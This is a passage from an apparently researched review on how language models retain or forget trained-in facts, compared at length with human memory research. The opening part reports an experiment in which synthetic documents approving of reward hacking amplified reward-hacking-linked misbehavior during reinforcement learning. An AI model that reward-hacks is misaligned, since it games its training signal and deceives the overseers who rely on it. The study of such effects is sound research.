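| Documents approving of reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The documents made the increase about four times as large instead of preventing it. In the model without synthetic documents, a prompt expressing the same approval during reinforcement learning prevented the increase. Passing the tests of belief depth therefore did not guarantee that the implanted idea would shape later learning as intended.

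Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking to consequentialism (the view that an action's results determine whether it is right), did have the intended effect. After the same reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often, although reward hacking did not have this effect on the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one.

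That conclusion fits the difficulty of implanting egregious claims, but it rests on one model and one example of each kind. Jose and Stastny also note that the documents about reward hacking may have strengthened its link with misbehavior by discussing it so much. And because approval of reward hacking is an attitude, the conclusion might not hold for a fact such as the result of a vote.

The researchers tested the model's belief before reinforcement learning but not after it, so the experiment does not measure retention either. The model may have lost the belief, or it may have kept the belief but gained no protection from it. Jose and Stastny also describe an OpenAI experiment that comes closer to testing retention. Training on documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's behavior in situations like those in the documents, but the improvement disappeared after later training in reasoning.

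The closest evidence on individual facts is still O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty invented facts, taught one after another. They used only 24 examples per fact, which may have implanted the facts much less firmly than 40,000 documents would.

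## What human memory research explains and where the analogy fails

Researchers often describe forgetting in language models with terms from psychology, such as forgetting curves, interference and consolidation. If models forget for the same reasons people do, more than a century of memory experiments could help predict which facts a model will keep. But people and models could have similar forgetting curves for different reasons, or what we call forgetting in models could resemble human forgetting only in name.

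### Forgetting curves

In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how quickly he could relearn them after a delay. His measure, savings, is the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Ebbinghaus forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. He tested only himself, but Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, got similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Their curve probably jumps upward at 24 hours. If sleep causes the jump, language models have no counterpart to it, because their weights don't change between training runs.

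Ebbinghaus tried two formulas for his results, a power function and one based on the logarithm of time. Chang and colleagues' decay law for language models also uses the logarithm of time, but in a simpler form, a straight line. Most later studies of people favor a power law, according to *Retroactive interference model of forgetting*:

R(τ) ∝ τ^(−α)

R is the chance that a memory still exists after time τ. With an exponent α of 0.1, 79% of memories survive each tenfold increase in time, compared with only 32% when α is 0.5. In one study of people, the exponent rose from about 0.1 to 0.5 as time passed. The figures for single exposures in OLMo 2 imply a similar rise, from about 0.5 to 0.7.

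Similar curves are weak evidence of a similar cause, because many processes produce them. Suppose half of a model's facts lose half their strength every 10 steps, and the other half do so every 1,000 steps. Average strength falls to 75% after 10 steps, 47% after 100 and 25% after 1,000. That is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though each fact's half-life stays constant. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* describes a related problem in people. If memories differ in strength and people recall only those above some threshold, the recall curve can differ in shape from the curve of each memory's strength.

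"Time" also means something different in the two cases. Psychologists disagree about whether people forget because memories decay by themselves or because other memories interfere. A model stored on a disk for a year forgets nothing, so only later updates can cause forgetting. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, therefore measure a model's time as the total distance its weights have moved:

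model time = Σ ‖weights after step i − weights before step i‖

This resembles the measure in *Octen-WebGR*, which adds up learning rates. Models' forgetting curves match people's in shape, but the evidence doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

### Whether older memories fade more slowly

Jost's first law, from 1897, holds that if two memories are equally strong now, the older one will fade more slowly. His second law holds that further study will help the older one more. *Randomly fluctuating neural connections may implement a consolidation mechanism* reports that a detailed review found both laws describe many experiments fairly well. The first law seems to predict that a fact from pretraining will outlast an equally strong one learned later.

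However, *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* points out that the first law follows from the shape of the forgetting curve. Under exponential decay, a memory loses the same share of its strength in each period, whatever its age. Under a power law, the share it loses per unit of time is α/t, which shrinks as the memory's age t grows.

Chang and colleagues' curve gives a similar result. Suppose two facts each still have a gain of 1.0 in log-probability, but the model last saw one 10 steps ago and the other 1,000 steps ago. On the curve that reaches zero after 20,800 steps, the newer fact will have a gain of 0.40 left after another 1,000 steps, and the older one 0.77. But to have 1.0 left now, the older fact must have started with a gain of about 3.3, compared with 1.3 for the newer one. The older fact fades more slowly because the model learned it more strongly and it has already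 passed the steepest part of the curve, not because age changed how the model stores it.

On this curve, the law reverses for facts last seen more than about 7,700 steps ago, because the older fact is closer to losing all of its gain. That part of the curve is an extrapolation, so the reversal may not happen in practice.

The comparisons between late-learned and pretraining facts don't test Jost's law, because the facts were not equally strong at the start. Wen and Zhang's edits had much higher probabilities than their pretraining facts, and Chen and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on only the new facts. To test the law, researchers would need to match the two kinds of fact on log-probability, then train the model further. They would also need to record when each pretraining fact last appeared in the training data, because a common one may have appeared shortly before pretraining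 ended.

### The spacing effect

People generally remember more when they spread out their study than when they repeat it without a break. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 839 measurements from 317 experiments and found that the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the test. But most of this evidence covers short periods. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) noted that of more than 400 reports, only about a dozen tested people after a day or longer.

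The effect of spacing is hard to isolate because spreading out repetitions often moves the last one closer to the test. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) illustrates this problem with a simulated memory that stores each repetition separately and adds more noise to older ones. After 30 simulated days, the memory retained 99% of facts with widely spaced repetitions and 23% of those with no spacing. The paper acknowledges that the most recent copy may explain the whole difference.

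The same problem affects a test that put facts in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023), a model recalled a list of facts better when filler text separated the list from its repetition. But the filler also moved the repetition closer to the question.

Recency has a large effect on language models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on data in which each secret string appeared eight times. It moved all eight appearances earlier or later while keeping their relative spacing and the learning rate constant. Median exposure, which measures how easily an attacker could guess a string, was 3.7 for early placement and 13.3 for late placement. Exposure uses a base-2 log scale, so late placement made the strings nearly 800 times easier to guess.

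Chang and colleagues' decay curve predicts the opposite of the human spacing effect when closely and widely spaced schedules end with an exposure at the same time. Suppose a model sees a fact ten times, each exposure adds 0.2 to the fact's log-probability, and each gain fades separately. If the exposures are 100 steps apart, a total gain of 0.54 remains 1,000 steps after the last one. If they are 1,000 steps apart, about 0.3 remains, because the earlier gains have had longer to fade. The Hubble models also memorized less when the same number of copies was spread over a longer training run. Spacing can help only if a longer gap makes the next exposure add more or makes the gain from that exposure last longer.

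### Waiting until a model has partly forgotten

There is some evidence that a gap between exposures makes the next one more useful. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million weights on web text without repeating any of it. The model predicted recently seen text better than new text, but most of this advantage disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens later. The timing was the same throughout training, from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens. In another experiment, text repeated after a gap of 4 billion tokens lowered the loss on unseen text as quickly as new text did.

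The likely reason is that a model that still predicts a text well has little loss on it, so training on it again produces only small updates. Once the model has forgotten the text, the same words produce larger updates. This resembles Jost's second law, but the explanation doesn't require older memories to be stored differently.

Zuo and colleagues also repeated 800 million tokens of mathematics, with different amounts of web text in each pass:

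| Total tokens in each pass | Number of passes at which accuracy on a mathematics test peaked |
|---|---|
| 850 million | about 30 |
| 950 million | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | about 175 |

Increasing each pass to 3.2 billion tokens brought no clear further benefit. Spacing cannot fully explain these results, because adding just 50 million tokens of web text to the mathematics greatly improved accuracy while barely lengthening the gap. The experiment tested mathematical skill, so it does not show whether spacing makes individual facts last longer.

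In people, spacing may work by making memories more stable. *Randomly fluctuating neural connections may implement a consolidation mechanism* proposes that connections in the brain move at random between more and less stable states, and that spaced learning gives more of them time to become stable. A weight in a language model is a single number with no such states, and under ordinary training it doesn't become harder to change just because it has held a fact for a long time.

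### Scheduling reviews as in flashcard programs

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied SuperMemo-2, a review schedule designed for human learners, to continued pretraining. After two successful reviews, each further success multiplies the gap before the next review by an "ease factor" that starts at 2.5. With steady good results, the gaps are 1, 6, 15 and 38 training steps. If the model predicts an example badly, the gap returns to one step.

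The researchers trained two models on recent changes to Wikipedia articles and tested them on questions about the older versions. In all the replay methods, older articles made up about 20% of the training data. The table shows the percentage of questions about the older articles that each model answered correctly:

| Continued pretraining | TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) |
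|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 50.2 |
| New text only | 11.7 | 43.0 |
| Replay of random older examples | 25.2 | 46.2 |
| Replay of the hardest older examples | 27.4 | not tested |
| Replay on the SuperMemo-2 schedule | 49.0 | 51.6 |

The large improvement in TinyLlama is less convincing than it looks. The questions were multiple-choice in the style of MMLU, which gives four options per question, so guessing should get about 25% right. A score of 11.7% suggests the model had trouble with the format, not just that it had forgotten facts. The result was also very sensitive to the amount of replay. Raising the share of older articles from 20% to 35% cut accuracy on them from 49.6% to 23.4%, even though the model was trained on more of them.

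For Llama, the scheduled method scored 5.4 points higher than random replay, with an uncertainty of about 2 points on each score. The model's accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 77.6% to 6.8% with random replay, but only to 38.8% with no replay. Atreya and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so an unusually bad run may have made random replay look worse than it is.

Feng and colleagues scheduled reviews in model time, which they measured by how far the weights moved. They defined a "day" as the distance moved in the first 24 steps of a task, then replayed older material after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. After training on five text-classification tasks in sequence, a small Qwen model averaged 72.9%, compared with 65.1% for replay at fixed intervals. But another method inspired by Ebbinghaus reached 71.5%, and Feng and colleagues also penalized weight changes during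 replay, so the timing may have contributed little.

A good schedule may therefore make replay more efficient. But the spacing effects in people and language models have little in common beyond the name and a general benefit from reviewing what has faded.

### Catastrophic interference

Psychologists noticed severe forgetting in neural networks long before language models existed. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single-digit number, in either order, and then on the 17 sums that add 2. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten rounds, and to 0% by 15.

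*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares how people and a neural network did on the same memory task. People learned word pairs such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then learned a new partner for each first word, such as "banana" for "locomotive". Afterward, they could still recall more than half of the original pairs. The network lost nearly all of the original pairs before it got any of the new ones right, even though its input indicated which list to use.

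The sums test retention, because learning 2 + 5 doesn't contradict 1 + 5. The word pairs are closer to a test of overwriting. French traces both failures to the network's use of one set of weights for everything it learns. Sharing weights lets a network apply what it knows to new cases, but it also lets new learning disturb old knowledge. Language models also share weights and learn by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change. This similarity in mechanism is between old and new neural networks, and people forget much more gradually in the same task.

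Early researchers also found that prior training could protect a network. In an experiment that French describes, McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random examples from a highly regular domain. New examples then no longer caused catastrophic interference, because they resembled the old ones and learning them required little change. This protection doesn't seem to extend to arbitrary facts. Zucchet and colleagues' model had learned thousands of biographies, but it quickly lost many of them when it trained on biographies of new people.

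But forgetting can slow down even for arbitrary material. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models memorized a series of random strings one after another. As they memorized more strings, they forgot earlier ones more slowly and learned new ones faster. Forgetting also depends on what the model learns later, as O'Neill and colleagues found when they taught later facts through varied examples.

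The savings measure suggests that some of this forgetting is shallow. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks could often relearn lost material very quickly, though French notes that later research found exceptions. Tests that retrain a language model, such as Sheikh's, apply the same idea. Fast relearning shows that the weights still contain something useful, but not that the model could give the answer without more training.

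### Recovering a document before seeing it again

Interference can also reverse without any review. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned the open model Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten updates on each article, and repeated the sequence five times. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as expected until about the 60th article, then started to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass.

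The recovery disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order in every pass, so it depended on the sequence. It was weak in a model with 160 million weights and much stronger in one with 410 million. It also occurred less strongly in models with no pretraining.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the order of the articles, though it never saw two together, because training made neighboring articles' internal representations more similar. In their simplified model, one part of the network adapts quickly to the current article while another changes slowly. When the next article arrives, the fast part still fits the previous one, and the slow part moves the new article's representation toward the previous article's. After several passes, the representations form a circle in training order. As training moves around the circle toward an article, the loss on that article falls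 before the model trains on it again.

This fits the gradient formula from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which an update lowers the loss on old material if the old and new gradients point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues found that the effect worked both ways, since training on an article also lowered the loss on the one before it.

The researchers compare the effect to a person who anticipates breakfast while taking a shower. This is only an analogy, because the experiment does not show that people recover memories by the same process. It does show that a model's memory of its training text need not decline steadily. However, ordinary pretraining shuffles its documents, and the researchers measured loss on the training articles, not whether the model could answer questions about them.

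### Fast and slow memory systems

McClelland and colleagues argue that the brain avoids catastrophic interference by having two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays memories to the neocortex during recall, rest and sleep, and each replay changes the neocortex slightly. Over time, the neocortex can support a memory without the hippocampus. Psychologists call this process consolidation.

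The main evidence comes from damage to the hippocampus. After an operation removed large parts of it on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older ones seemed intact. In two experiments on rats, damage within a day of learning reduced memory to chance, while later damage did much less harm. The brain therefore seems to have changed how or where it stored the memory during the delay.

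McClelland and colleagues used a small network to show why the neocortex should learn slowly. After training it on facts about plants and animals, they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to predict that other animals could also swim but not fly. When they mixed the penguin with the earlier facts, learning took longer but caused very little interference.

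Fine-tuning on new facts alone resembles the first method, and replay resembles the second. Replay matches part of the theory's mechanism because it interleaves old and new material so that one set of weights can fit both. But a developer has to choose the material and add it to the training data. When Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated the theory, Kumaran told R&D World that it had inspired a game-playing AI system's memory buffer, which stores recent play and replays it during training.

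Standard language-model training has no fast buffer and no offline consolidation. Text in a prompt is a little like a fast buffer, because the model can use it immediately without changing its weights. But the information is lost once the prompt is removed, unless someone trains the model on it. O'Neill and colleagues' distillation experiments transferred facts from a prompt to the weights, but those facts survived less well than facts taught through varied examples.

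A language model has no second memory system, so a pretraining fact does not become more secure simply because time has passed. The falling learning rate at the end of pretraining can protect facts in a way that resembles consolidation, but only until the next round of training raises the rate again.

### New facts that fit existing knowledge

The brain can sometimes consolidate memories quickly. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and Memory Consolidation*, taught rats to find differently flavored food in different places. According to Science News' *Rats take fast route to remembering*, the rats needed a month to learn six pairs of flavors and places. They could then learn a new pair in one trial and remember it for at least two weeks. New memories also became independent of the hippocampus unusually quickly. Tse and colleagues conclude that the rats had built a schema, a framework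 of related knowledge that could absorb new pairs.

How this works in the brain is still uncertain. *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011) reported a later experiment in which learning new pairs strongly activated genes in the prefrontal cortex, and drugs targeting this area could prevent the learning. The researchers say this challenges the idea of separate fast and slow systems.

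Language models also learn some facts more easily when those facts fit what they already know. Mehri and Schütze's models generalized better when pretraining had organized the relevant facts well, and Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims took hold more readily. The mechanism may also be roughly similar, because new learning that reuses existing structure needs to change less of it. McClelland notes that catastrophic interference can occur when a network rapidly learns information inconsistent with what it already knows.

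The language-model experiments measured learning, generalization or acceptance, whereas Tse and colleagues also showed that the rats' new memories lasted. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's small test, latent knowledge sped up learning but did not clearly protect facts from loss. The new biographies that disrupted Zucchet and colleagues' model had exactly the structure it had learned best, so familiar structure is not enough to prevent disruption either.
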